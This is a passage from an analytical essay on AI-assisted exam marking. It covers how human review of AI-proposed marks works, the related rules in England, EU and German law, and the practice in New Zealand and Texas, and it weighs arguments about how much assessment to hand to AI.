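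A board could also hide which scores come from the AI. Khan and colleagues showed teachers three anonymous scores for each of ten student projects: one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI and one combined. The teaching assistant's score was the most popular for six projects and the AI's for four. The combined score was never the most popular. Hiding the source would stop a reviewer from deferring to a score because it came from an AI, but the score could still anchor her judgment, and she would no longer know to look for the system's usual mistakes.

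*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered experiment that may provide better evidence. It includes the group missing from the earlier experiment, teachers who see no suggested mark. Another group sees the AI's mark with a one-sentence reason. A convincing reason might help teachers spot a bad mark, or make them more likely to accept it.

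### Where the saved hours come from

Suppose a university has 300 scripts to mark. For each one, an examiner spends 15 minutes reading it, comparing it with the mark scheme and deciding on a mark, and another five writing comments. The university then buys a system that proposes the marks and drafts the comments.

| What the examiner does | Minutes per script | Hours for 300 scripts | Hours saved |
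|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything without AI | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads and judges every script, but leaves the comments to the system | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| Skims every script and accepts or changes the mark | 3 | 15 | 85 |

She saves the first 25 hours by not writing comments, though checking the drafts would take up some of that time. She saves the other 60 hours, which make the skim so attractive, entirely by leaving out reading and thinking. At 250 words a minute, she gets halfway through a 1,500-word essay in three minutes. A good example in the second half won't help the student if the system has missed it too.

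Even if an AI system marked all 300 scripts in a second, a person who had to judge each of them would still need 75 hours. A university that says it has cut marking time by 85% and still reviews every mark properly is probably wrong about one of those claims.

Checking an AI's grades carefully can mean redoing the grading. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants oversaw an AI system that graded tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, and one complained that "You still had to read everything". Others prioritized tests with zero or full points, or those where a few more points would have let the student pass. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is understandable but would not help the students most likely to have a wrong mark.

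### Which marks somebody can answer for

The 15 hours that the examiner spends skimming 300 scripts would also let her read 60 of them properly. Most ways of organising a human check are really ways of choosing which scripts to read:

| Design | Examiner hours for 300 scripts | What it preserves | Who can answer for one particular mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel marking, with the AI mark hidden | 75, plus time to settle disagreements | An independent human view of every script | The examiner, if her mark stands |
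| Borderline scripts only | 15, if there are 60 of them | A proper reading where a small error matters most | The examiner, for those 60 |
| Random sample of 10% | 7.5 | An estimate of how often the system goes wrong | The examiner, for those 30 |
| Statistical monitoring | None spent on reading scripts | A warning if the marks as a whole drift | Nobody |

Parallel marking helps the student most. It can also save time if an exam already has two human markers. If two examiners each spend 15 minutes per script, marking 300 scripts takes 150 hours in total. Replacing one examiner with an AI system saves 75 hours, less the time spent settling disagreements, and a person still judges every script.

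Karjus and colleagues suggest an arrangement like this, with a human moderator for large discrepancies, and say that the final decision remains human. That is true when the moderator decides, but less clearly true when the discrepancy is small. If the rules average an examiner's 54 and the system's 48, the essay gets 51, a mark nobody judged it to be worth. The examiner can defend her 54, but the board has to answer for the averaging.

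Having a person read only borderline scripts focuses effort where a few marks can decide whether a student gets a place. AlGhamdi points out that disagreements between the AI and a human marker affect students near grade boundaries most, though he relies on human review of every grade to protect them. A borderline rule works only if the system's marks are roughly right. The reviewer would never see an essay that deserved 60 and got 35. The number of borderline scripts also grows with the number of grades. If there is a boundary every ten marks, reviewing everything within two marks of a boundary covers five marks in every ten, or about half the scripts.

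The reviewer shouldn't know the proposed mark in this design either. If everything in her pile scored between 45 and 54, she knows roughly what mark the system proposed before she starts reading, so the board should mix in some clear passes and fails.

A board might instead let the system choose which scripts a person checks. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that such systems flag uncertain or inconsistent cases, and leaves the instructor responsible for the final grades. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests having several models mark each answer and sending a person only the answers they disagree on most. This is inexpensive and probably better than choosing at random, but it misses any mistake that all the models share. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*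 (2026) reports that there is still no systematic method for deciding when to defer to a human reviewer. It tested AI grading only on quizzes worth about 10% of the course grade.

Random sampling, repeated over many exams, would give the board an unbiased estimate of the system's error rate. Borderline review can't do this because borderline scripts aren't typical. But random sampling would be a poor way to find the individual students affected. If the system gets 2% of marks seriously wrong, six of the 300 marks are bad, and a sample of 30 scripts has only about a 47% chance of including even one of them.

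Statistical monitoring gives people the least contact with the essays. Williamson mentions it as a possible role for human experts if AI became the primary marker, but leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires. Monitoring could reveal that the system had become three marks harsher since last year, but would be unlikely to reveal that one essay got 48 when it deserved 54, because a six-mark error in one of 300 essays moves the average by 0.02 marks.

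With sampling or monitoring, the board can answer for its process but not for most individual marks, because nobody has read those essays.

A re-mark on request can provide an independent human check, as long as the new marker can't see the AI mark. But it may come too late to save a student's university place, and a student who passed with 58 but deserved 64 will probably never ask for one.

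## What examination rules and law require

Rules limit what an exam board may leave to a machine, however many hours it would save. They also determine, at least on paper, who has to answer to the student with the 48. The limits vary widely between places. An examiner in a German state law exam must read every script, whereas New Zealand and Texas let a machine mark some school tests first.

### England's exams and the word "person"

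Ofqual bars AI from marking alone partly because it defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which involves using criteria to judge what level a learner has reached. The awarding body Gateway Qualifications (2023) quotes this definition in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* and concludes that an AI system working alone doesn't fit it. Gateway applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves as well as to its own exams. Ofqual (2026), in slides for a conference of exams officers, also applies the rule to every component of a qualification, including coursework.

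A definition alone would be a weak reason, since Ofqual could rewrite it. Ofqual (2024) adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make results unfair, and that it prefers to be cautious until there is better evidence. About 240 awarding organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year under its rules, so a fault in one popular system could affect many people. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, gave MPs a reason closer to accountability when he told them that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). In a July speech reported by Dyson (2026) in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, he added that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it in cases nobody anticipated. He also said that AI was already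 cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system.

Better technology would weaken only some of these reasons. A system that made fewer mistakes than examiners would address the worry about inaccuracy, but it still wouldn't be a person, and its marks might be just as hard to challenge. Ofqual seems open to changing its position, since its blog post (Ofqual, 2026) describes AI as nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking "for the moment".

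The rule doesn't ban the machines that mark multiple-choice papers. Ofqual uses a government definition of AI as adaptive, meaning it can go beyond its designers' intended purpose, and autonomous, meaning it can make decisions without a human. A computer that applies a marking grid set by experts is neither. An older essay-scoring engine is harder to classify because its formula stays fixed while it marks, but the weights in that formula come from past marks rather than directly from an expert.

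Ofqual updated its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026 and now puts more emphasis on innovation and growth, but the rule itself doesn't seem to have changed. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice on the website of BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

If an examiner skims the essay for three minutes and accepts the proposed 48, a person has taken part, so the AI system isn't literally the "sole" marker. Williamson writes that what type and degree of human involvement is enough for accountability "remains a key regulatory question". Her paper also states the rule in two ways, excluding AI as the sole means of deciding a mark in some places and as a "sole or primary marker" in another. The second version is much stricter, because a system whose marks stand unless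 a hurried examiner objects looks very much like the primary marker.

Ofqual's general conditions give another reason to doubt that a skim is enough. They require assessors to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. An examiner who has read half of an essay can understand the criteria, but it's hard to see how she has applied them to the other half.

NCFE's *New research highlights opportunities and barriers for digital innovation in assessment* reports that 79% of the awarding organisations surveyed wanted clearer regulatory guidance. More than 60% named a group of investment priorities that included AI-assisted marking.

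Late in 2026 the same uncertainty led to a public row about coursework. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, an aggregator's second-hand account, reports that the exam boards' joint council, the JCQ, had published guidance letting teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework. A director at St Paul's School in London objected that teachers had no training for this and that nothing restricted which chatbot they used. The council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. Both sides could be describing the guidance correctly, because that rule gives very little detail on how a teacher and a chatbot should mark together.

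Whether or not an AI system can be accountable for grades, the awarding organisation has to satisfy Ofqual that it followed the rules. A student who wants the mark of 48 changed appeals through the school to the awarding organisation.

### Academic judgement at universities

Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees. If a university in England or Wales doesn't resolve a student's complaint through its own procedures, the student can take it to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But the Higher Education Act 2004 stops the OIA from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so the OIA can examine whether the university followed its marking procedure, but not whether an essay deserved its mark. Courts in England have long taken a similar approach, and Nagl notes that American courts also defer to the academic judgement of faculty.

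The university must answer for how it marks, but no outside body will judge the mark itself. The justification is expertise, since the Office of the Independent Adjudicator counts a decision as academic judgement only if an academic expert's opinion is essential to it, so the fact that an academic made the decision is not enough.

Jim Dickinson, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), argues that universities could lose this protection by accident:

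1. The protection exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view.
2. If a marker only accepts a system's proposal, perhaps no expert has formed one.
3. Whether anyone formed a view is a question of fact, not of academic judgement.
4. So the OIA can look into it.

On this argument a student can't dispute the expert's opinion, but can dispute whether there was one.

The OIA's closest case to this issue, from July 2025, is summarised in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). An MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said a detection tool had found that AI wrote some of the feedback. The university denied using AI. It said that markers worked from a template and a standardised marking scheme, which would explain the generic tone. The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university could reasonably trust the staff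 member's account of the marking over an unreliable detection tool, and it treated the complaint about feedback quality as a challenge to academic judgement. It also noted that two people had marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

The OIA accepted that a person had done the marking, so the case doesn't show what it would do about an AI mark. But the case does show how much can depend on the marker's own account. If the university had openly used AI to propose the mark, the marker would have had to describe what she did after receiving the proposal. Saying that she read the dissertation and agreed with the mark would be a good answer, and much better than saying that she had three minutes.

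Nobody has yet ruled on Dickinson's argument, and it is probably narrower than his title suggests. The Act protects *matters* of academic judgement, and the mark an essay deserves is still such a matter when a machine has marked it. A student who claims that their essay was worth 54 would presumably fail as before. Complaining that no expert ever judged the essay has a better chance of success, but would probably win the student a proper marking rather than a higher mark. An examiner who reads the whole essay and then agrees with the system has also formed a view, even if seeing the system's mark of 48 first influenced it.

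A university that defends a mark as academic judgement has to maintain that an expert's opinion was essential. That position is hard to maintain if the university also tells staff that the AI system marks well enough that nobody needs to read the students' work.

### The AI Act's division of labour

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Such systems are legal, but the Act divides the duties that apply to them between the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it. If an EU university gave the 48, the vendor would usually be the provider and the university the deployer.

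Nagl lists what the provider of an AI system and the university using it would have to do. The provider must manage risks, look after the quality of its data, document the system, make it keep logs, make it accurate and robust against manipulation, and design it so that people can oversee it. The university must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, keep the logs, and tell candidates that it is using the system on them. A public university must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the system. Candidates may demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

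The Act can exempt a system from these requirements if it only prepares a human evaluation. Nagl thinks a system that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify, even if its vendor calls it an assistant, because the proposal shapes the decision even when an examiner reviews it. A tool that sorts scripts by question number would be much more likely to qualify.

The EU has postponed the provider and deployer duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. A university that uses AI to mark an exam in June 2027 will not have to meet them for that exam.

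They also wouldn't cover everything a reviewer needs. The Act covers the authority to change a mark, which is one of the conditions for answering for it, but doesn't set a minimum time per essay. A university could appoint a competent examiner with full power to overrule the system and still have her review 20 essays an hour.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing an exam and losing a university place would very probably count. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A member state could therefore pass a law to allow machine marking.

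An obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person sign off on the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score because it hadn't calculated it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it.

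The student with the 48 is in a similar position, because the examiner and the system's owner each say the other is responsible. If the examiner nearly always accepts what the system proposes, the ruling suggests that the real decision was made when the system produced the 48, and that the examiner's signature changed very little. Nagl draws this conclusion for exams. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and Nagl warns that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making it a solely automated decision.

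The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a university may run the marking system itself, in which case it is responsible for both the score and the signature. It's also unclear how strongly an examiner may draw on a proposed mark, and Nagl describes the meaning of substantive review as unsettled. If an examiner changes one mark in ten, that figure alone doesn't show whether she judged the other nine.

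The GDPR also gives students some smaller protections. A candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so an exam body needs a legal basis and a processing contract before it sends scripts to an AI company. When a decision is solely automated, the student can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that produced it. The student would learn more from this than from the mark alone, but might still not learn why a particular example earned nothing.

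The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, as long as the organisation tells the people affected, lets them put their case and contest the decision, and provides human intervention if they want it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, so it still matters whether the person who signs off a mark has really reviewed it. For most marks in the UK, students now have a right to human intervention after the decision, but no general right to have a person involved from the start. Ofqual's rule still requires human involvement for the qualifications it regulates. For degrees, the argument about academic judgement may now matter more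 than data protection.

### The German examiner's own judgement

German examination law requires the most of the individual examiner. It developed around exams that control entry to a profession, and the courts protect that entry under the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. Nagl describes how this law applies to the state law exams.

Examiners have a margin of judgement. Each sets her own standards for a task and doesn't have to share them with other examiners, but she must apply them to every script alike. She may depart from a point scheme, which is only an aid. Courts mostly leave her to judge how persuasive or well organised an answer is, but they do check whether she read the script completely and correctly, applied her standards equally, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations.

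A court would probably respect an examiner's judgement that the second example in the disputed essay is weak. If the examiner never noticed the example, a court can intervene, because failing to read the complete script falls outside the margin.

Courts also check in full whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer as wrong. Law problems often have several reasonable solutions, and a candidate who argues consistently for one with weighty reasons must not lose the point because the model solution takes another. Fairness also requires that examiners not mark down a step just because it rests on an earlier mistake. If a candidate wrongly decides that a contract exists and then reasons correctly that the buyer must pay, the examiner may mark down the first step for that mistake but not the second. These rules are demanding for a human examiner, and Nagl found no study that had tested an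 automatic grader on either alternative solutions or mistakes that follow from earlier ones.

The examiner must also read each script personally and evaluate it independently. Letting the second examiner see the first one's grade doesn't breach federal constitutional law, so an examiner can apparently know another's opinion and still be independent. This doesn't settle whether examiners may also see a mark proposed by a machine, but such a mark couldn't replace reading the script.

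An examiner's responsibility continues after the result. She must give the candidate the essential reasons for the grade, but need not justify every point. If the candidate raises substantiated objections, she must reconsider the grade herself, and no other body may do this for her. An AI marker would be poorly suited to this duty, especially if the developer had since replaced it.

### Where machines mark first

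In New Zealand, the Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses AI to mark the reading, writing and maths tests that pupils need for the NCEA, the country's main school qualification. A paper from the secondary teachers' union, described in the Otago Daily Times, quotes the authority as reporting more than 80% agreement between the AI and human markers. According to the paper, this level of agreement is at least as good as that between humans, and it helped the authority cut its check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34.

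Thirty-four people can check about a third as many scripts as 100, if they work the same hours. That may be reasonable if the AI marks are good. But "80% agreement" is imprecise. If it means that the AI and a human give different results on one script in five, it matters a lot whether those scripts are near the pass mark and whether a check marker sees them.

The union has an interest in keeping teachers involved and wants people to retain control of high-stakes marking. Still, its paper calls these results accurate, while warning that agreement is much weaker on complex work. The paper also reports that the education minister wants the authority to be able to use automated marking by 2028, even for assignments that schools have traditionally assessed themselves.

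In Texas, a person might not judge an essay marked by the scoring engine unless a district challenges the score and risks the $50 fee. German law requires an examiner to judge the work before it receives a grade.

The tests and systems in Texas, New Zealand and England differ, but the main difference is in what the authorities permit. These arrangements aren't evidence that marking is easier in Texas or New Zealand than in England. An agreement rate high enough for a machine to mark first in New Zealand would not make it lawful for the same machine to be the sole marker of an English GCSE.

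### Who the rules hold to account

The examiner who skimmed the disputed essay for three minutes would fare very differently under these regimes:

| Rules | Who must answer | To whom | Would the skim be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's rules for England | The awarding organisation | Ofqual, and the student on appeal | Unsettled |
| Complaints about universities in England and Wales | The university | The student, and the adjudicator on matters other than academic judgement | It might leave the mark open to challenge |
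| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider and the deployer | Public authorities, and a candidate who asks for an explanation | Doubtful if she had no real chance to intervene |
| EU data protection law | The organisation responsible for the decision | The student, regulators and courts | Probably not, unless an exception applies |
| German examination law | The examiner and the examining authority | The candidate and the courts | No |
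| New Zealand's literacy and numeracy tests | The Qualifications Authority | Pupils and the government | Probably, since a machine marks first |
| Texas's state tests | The state's education agency | Districts and the public | Yes, since some essays get no human reading |

No AI system appears in the second column. The law comes closest to putting one there in Article 22, under which a machine can in effect make a decision, but the student's rights are against the organisation that used it. SCHUFA, for example, had to answer for the score its formula produced. The logs and documents required by the AI Act similarly make a system accountable only in the sense that people can use them to question its provider and deployer.

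This agreement between lawmakers doesn't prove that an AI system could never be accountable. They may not have considered it, and a parliament could give a marking system legal duties, though this would raise all the problems of an electronic person with no money. The rules do show that a system can be allowed to mark without having a duty to answer for its marks, as in New Zealand and Texas. When a Texas district disputes a score, the state, not the scoring engine, decides whether to change the score or charge the district.

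## How far assessment may be handed to AI

Even if every exam had a person or body accountable for its grades, as the state is in Texas, that person or body would still have to decide how much of the marking to leave to an AI system.

### The task and the authority

An exam board delegates a task when it has someone else do the work, and it delegates authority when it treats their answer as final. It can do one without the other. If an AI system reads 10,000 scripts and its marks only prompt a second look at some of them, it does a lot of work but has no authority. If two examiners mark every script and the system settles their disagreements, it reads far fewer scripts but decides the final mark for each one it reads.

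Williamson reports a test from legal research, under which an AI system is the real decision-maker if its output takes effect automatically. This can happen through a person, for instance when her employer has told her to approve the output. An examiner who disagrees with a proposed mark of 48 has the authority if she can write 54 and go on to the next essay. If she has to fill in a form and persuade a manager, the system has much of that authority, whatever her job title.

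A board remains accountable for whatever it delegates, but that doesn't make it right to delegate everything. A surgeon who let a visitor make the first cut would be fully accountable for the result, but letting the visitor do it would still be wrong. Limits on AI marking therefore need a separate justification, and people have offered at least four.

### Being marked by someone who understands

Students in England expect trained examiners to mark their exams. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, calls this a legitimate expectation that anyone using AI must take seriously. Williamson says such expectations can come from an explicit promise or an established practice. Students take standardised exams on the understanding that employers and universities will value the results. Even if every mark was right, a board that switched to AI marking in May would change the terms for students who had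 spent two years preparing for exams marked by examiners.

Understanding probably matters most when an answer is odd. Williamson points out that even a weak examiner can understand the sentences in front of her, so she can rely on that understanding when an essay fits none of the descriptions in the mark scheme.

The best objection is that an expectation based on a practice can change when the practice does. A board could announce AI marking three years ahead, and students who then chose the course could hardly say it had misled them. Students also expect their grades to be right. No More Marking's *The ethics of AI assessment* reports that some students and teachers were shocked to learn that a GCSE English Literature student has only a 52% chance of getting the "true grade". It would be strange to keep human marking because students expect it if that made their grades less accurate.

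Fair notice therefore resolves most of this argument, but it doesn't satisfy the wish for a human reader. In Tech & Learning's *AI Is Getting Better At Grading. Should Teachers Use It To Grade?*, the education researcher Steve Graham wonders what the purpose of writing would be if nobody else read it. A pupil has more reason to want to be read by a teacher than by an anonymous examiner who will never reply.

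### Keeping the standard up to date

Examiners help to shape the standard they apply. Williamson cites Baird and Black, who describe marking in exams like A levels as based on values that examiners draw from their subject, their teaching and the wider culture. Suppose a history mark scheme rewards "perceptive use of sources". Over ten years, historians take recorded interviews more seriously, schools teach them, and examiners start to give credit for them, although the scheme's wording hasn't changed. A system trained on marks from 2026 would still apply the 2026 standard in 2036.

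But an LLM that works from written instructions needn't be stuck in this way. The board could decide each year what counts as "perceptive", publish the decision and change the instructions, which seems more open than letting the standards of thousands of examiners drift. Standardisation already brings ordinary examiners into line with the principal examiner, so they aren't free to set the standard either.

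This objection shows only that some of the markers must be human. The standard would fail if the people revising the instructions had stopped reading ordinary scripts, because they would be slow to notice that students had begun to answer differently. Students might also learn to write in a bland or flowery style because it earns marks, a risk Williamson mentions, and somebody has to read the essays to see that happening.

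### Staying good at marking

Many examiners in England are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks in summer. Williamson worries that replacing them with AI would drain expertise from both schools and exam boards, and leave the boards vulnerable if a system failed. The New Zealand union paper covered in the Otago Daily Times' *AI should assist teachers, not replace them* similarly reports that teachers who mark external exams find it valuable professional learning, because it shows them how students respond and what examiners expect.

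Some loss of skill is harmless. No More Marking, which sells assessment services, wouldn't much mind if teachers never designed another worksheet but would be very concerned if they never read another essay.

One could object that examiners don't need to mark nearly as much as they do now to keep their expertise. An examiner who now marks 400 essays a summer might stay competent on 50, and a board could pay teachers to mark practice scripts. Williamson answers that boards have to get exams marked, whereas professional development may become a lower priority or lose its funding once the initial enthusiasm has passed.

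The argument from expertise is probably the strongest of the four, because better technology doesn't weaken it. As a system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers get less practice at finding them. Williamson also cites research suggesting that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is correct.

### Marking as part of teaching

In 2013 the online education venture edX announced software that marked essays. The philosopher Schulz (2014), in *Machine Grading and Moral Learning*, objected to the functionalist idea behind it, that anything producing a professor's marks and comments is as good as a professor. Schulz argues roughly as follows:

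1. Grading is a dealing between persons, in which one tries to correct and encourage the other.
2. Doing it well requires a view of what education is for and a concern for the student's good.
3. A machine has neither, and people judge machines by their efficiency.
4. So giving grading to machines replaces the standards of a relationship with the standard of efficiency.

He would not give a copied essay the same grade as an original one, even if the words were identical, because the copied essay doesn't express its supposed author's thinking. Similarly, a generated "I'm glad you took on the harder question" might match a teacher's comment word for word and still not be what the student wanted from the teacher.

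There is a little evidence for a difference of this kind. Libnanews' *IA and school correction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 students revised an argumentative text after getting comments from an AI system, comments from a teacher, or no substantial feedback. Both kinds of comment improved the texts by about the same amount, but students reported more motivation after the teacher's. The students knew whether the comments came from a teacher or an AI system, and the experiment covered only one institution and one round of revision. The result is also hard to reconcile with Schulz's claim that a machine cannot correct or suggest anything, which was more plausible in 2014.

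The best objection to Schulz's argument comes from his own account of good grading. He thinks a professor may give a clever but lazy student less than the work strictly merits, and a struggling but passionate one more. This might be kind in a small seminar, but it would be a scandal in a national exam, where boards hide candidates' names partly to prevent it. If the disputed essay had earned 52 and lost four marks because the examiner thought its author was coasting, the student would win an appeal. Schulz's argument therefore applies to a teacher responding to her own students, and much less to an exam board. He also doesn't object to mechanisation as such, and is happy for machines to dig tunnels and wash dishes.

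### The mistakes people already make

These arguments can make human marking sound better than it is. In *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, Schwartz (2025) describes an English teacher, Heather Van Otterloo, who tires about halfway through a stack of essays. She might then skip a comment she would have written 17 papers earlier, or mark a bit more leniently. A student's place in the pile has nothing to do with the essay, so this is unfair even though nobody intends it.

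Sarpong (2026), in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, says that feedback on the 40th script is guaranteed to be worse than on the fifth. He gives no measurements, and "guaranteed" is surely too strong, but most people who have marked 40 scripts will recognise the problem. He adds that academics also mark work they don't fully understand. An examiner who doesn't know the statistical method in a finance thesis may skim that chapter and rely on her reputation. Sarpong wants AI to check the details while the academic makes the judgement, though he admits this might not save much time.

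An AI grader should be compared with the marker a student would otherwise get. Michael Klymkowsky, a biologist quoted by Tech & Learning, thinks AI might already do better than graduate assistants who have too little time to grade a very large class.

Appiah (2024), in *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students' Papers?*, answers a schoolteacher who felt it was hypocritical to mark with AI while forbidding students to write with it. He sees no hypocrisy, because students need practice at writing, whereas the teacher already knows how to grade. He judges the tool by whether it appraises the work reliably and gives students the guidance they need. If it does, the teacher may have better uses for her time. But Appiah also tells her to review the annotated essays and check that she agrees, so that she keeps authority over the grading she delegates.

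No More Marking's *If students are banned from using AI, is it fair for teachers* argues that teachers are mostly like accountants rather than students. We care about how a student writes an essay, because the essay matters only as a sign of what the student has learned. With an accountant we care about the product, so we don't mind if software prepared the tax return, as long as the accountant answers for any errors.

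The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the system it describes in the same essay is more cautious than its argument. Two teachers still read every piece of writing, and the AI's judgements supplement theirs. The company explains that a ten-year-old cares whether the teacher has read the work, whereas nobody cares in that way about a tax return. Appiah's remark that the teacher doesn't need the practice is also doubtful, because a teacher in her first year does need it, and an experienced one might after five years of approving a machine's marks.

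The most serious argument for delegation is that refusing a better marker harms students. In the earlier comparison, examiners got 500 marks in 10,000 seriously wrong and a system got 200. Keeping the examiners would therefore give 300 more students a seriously wrong mark. These students are easy to overlook because none of them will ever know that the system would have got their mark right.

That is a strong reason to delegate, but its strength depends on who the 200 are. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 students write in a regional dialect and all 200 are among them. Their risk of a seriously wrong mark is then 20%, compared with 5% under the examiners, while everyone else's risk falls to zero. Williamson cites Newton's observation that the public tolerates random error in marking better than bias. His explanation is that societies adopted exams to replace bribery and nepotism, and random error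 involves no favouritism. This is little comfort to a student who has lost a place, but it means that a board must count mistakes by group before it claims to have helped students in general.

### Four assessments compared

How much assessment to delegate to AI depends on the stakes, how fully people can write down the criteria, and whether they can undo a mistake. The last example below is a station in a medical licensing exam, where a candidate might have eight minutes to explain a diagnosis to an actor playing a patient while an examiner watches.

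| Assessment | Stakes | Can the criteria be written down? | Can an error be undone? | What AI could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quiz | Low | Almost completely | Yes, within minutes | Mark alone, with the last word |
| Coursework essay | Moderate or high | Partly | Usually, before the grade is final | Draft comments, and give a second opinion after the teacher has marked |
| School-leaving exam | High | Depends on the question | The mark can, but the university place may be gone | Mark closed questions, and mark essays alongside an examiner |
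| Medical licensing station | High, for patients too | A checklist covers some of it | A wrong fail often can, a wrong pass may not be | Check for omissions, with examiners deciding |

Marking a vocabulary quiz requires comparing each answer with the right one, which researchers call matching. If the system wrongly rejects a spelling, the student is barely affected. The teacher should be more careful if she later uses the scores to decide who joins the top set, because the stakes depend on how the scores are used.

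Schulz's argument is strongest for coursework, because the teacher knows the student. There is also a more technical danger that, when only some teachers use AI, an exam board's correction to the whole school's marks will be unfair. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, August 2026) reports a study that made the finding in its title, and Jisc's *Ethics in principle and practice* (2026) warns of unequal experiences when staff in one institution adopt AI unevenly. Suppose two classes of the same size submit coursework. One teacher accepts AI marks that are four too high, and the other marks correctly by hand. The exam board checks a sample, finds the school two marks too generous on average, and takes two marks off every student. A student in the second class who deserved 51 now has 49 and fails. A student in the first class who deserved 48 was given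 52, keeps 50 and passes.

This makes hypocrisy look like the lesser worry about the guidance that lets English teachers use chatbots on coursework. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026) relays a critic's question about how teachers can tell children not to use AI if they use it themselves. Appiah answers that question well, but he has no answer for the student with 49, whose teacher did nothing wrong.

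For a school-leaving exam, a board should decide question by question how much marking to hand to AI. The subject is a poor guide, even for maths, which sounds easy to automate. Libnanews describes a study of 196 students in Turkey whose answers required mathematical reasoning. Four AI tools gave exactly the teachers' mark only about three times in ten. The teachers could disagree with one another too, so the tools weren't necessarily wrong when their marks differed, but they did sometimes credit students with reasoning that wasn't on the page.

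The licensing station differs from the others because the most dangerous mistake is a mark that is too high. A candidate who fails unfairly will complain, but nobody appeals against a pass, and patients may be harmed years later. There is also no written script, so nobody can re-mark the station unless someone filmed the eight minutes. A checklist can include asking about allergies, but it can hardly cover whether the candidate frightened the patient for no reason. These are reasons to leave the decision to examiners. The high stakes can also be a reason to use AI as an extra check, because it could protect somebody by noticing that a candidate never asked about allergies when a tired examiner missed it.

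### What each arrangement secures

Cambridge University Press & Assessment states that AI-based assessment must always keep a human in the loop, partly because this helps to establish the test provider's accountability. How much it helps depends on what the human can do. Accountability has four parts, which are explanation, questioning, judgement and consequence, and the usual proposals each secure only some of them:

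| Arrangement | What it helps to secure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named person for each award | Explanation and questioning | Her time, and the risk that she takes the blame for others |
| Telling students how AI was used | Questioning | More challenges, and perhaps less trust |
| Logs and a fixed model version | Evidence for explanation and judgement | Storage, privacy risks and slower improvements |
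| Appeal to a fresh human reading | Judgement, and a changed mark | Examiners' time in a busy month |
| Duties on the vendor by contract | Explanation to the board, and consequences for the vendor | A higher price |
| Power to withdraw the system | Consequence | Examiners in reserve |

It is easier to name someone as accountable for grades than to ensure that she can explain them. Draft principles for universities in Times Higher Education's *How should assessors use AI marking and feedback* make each module's lead examiner responsible for consistency among its markers, and require unwavering human accountability for quality and fairness. That works for a module with 60 essays. A lead examiner named as responsible for 10,000 marks could be contacted about them, but she could explain very few. Participants in Jisc's pilot therefore wanted support for educators as well as policies that make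 them responsible.

Telling a student that an AI system proposed their mark of 48 doesn't explain the mark, but a student who isn't told won't think to ask how long the examiner spent on it. Although Williamson reports that attempts to build trust through transparency sometimes backfire, an exam board that keeps quiet for this reason is relying on trust that it might not deserve.

Logs matter because the owner of a commercial model may change it without notice, and the board would then be unable to rerun the version that marked in June. If the board kept to one version, it would also keep that version's faults, because it would have to delay improvements until marking was over.

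A fresh reading is the most helpful option for the student with the 48. Ofqual warns that unreliable explanations make AI marks harder to challenge, but a new examiner can judge the essay and give her own reasons. If one student in ten asked for a fresh reading, and each took 15 minutes, 10,000 scripts would lead to 250 hours of work. In England, the board would also need a rule that let the new mark replace the old one without proof of a marking error.

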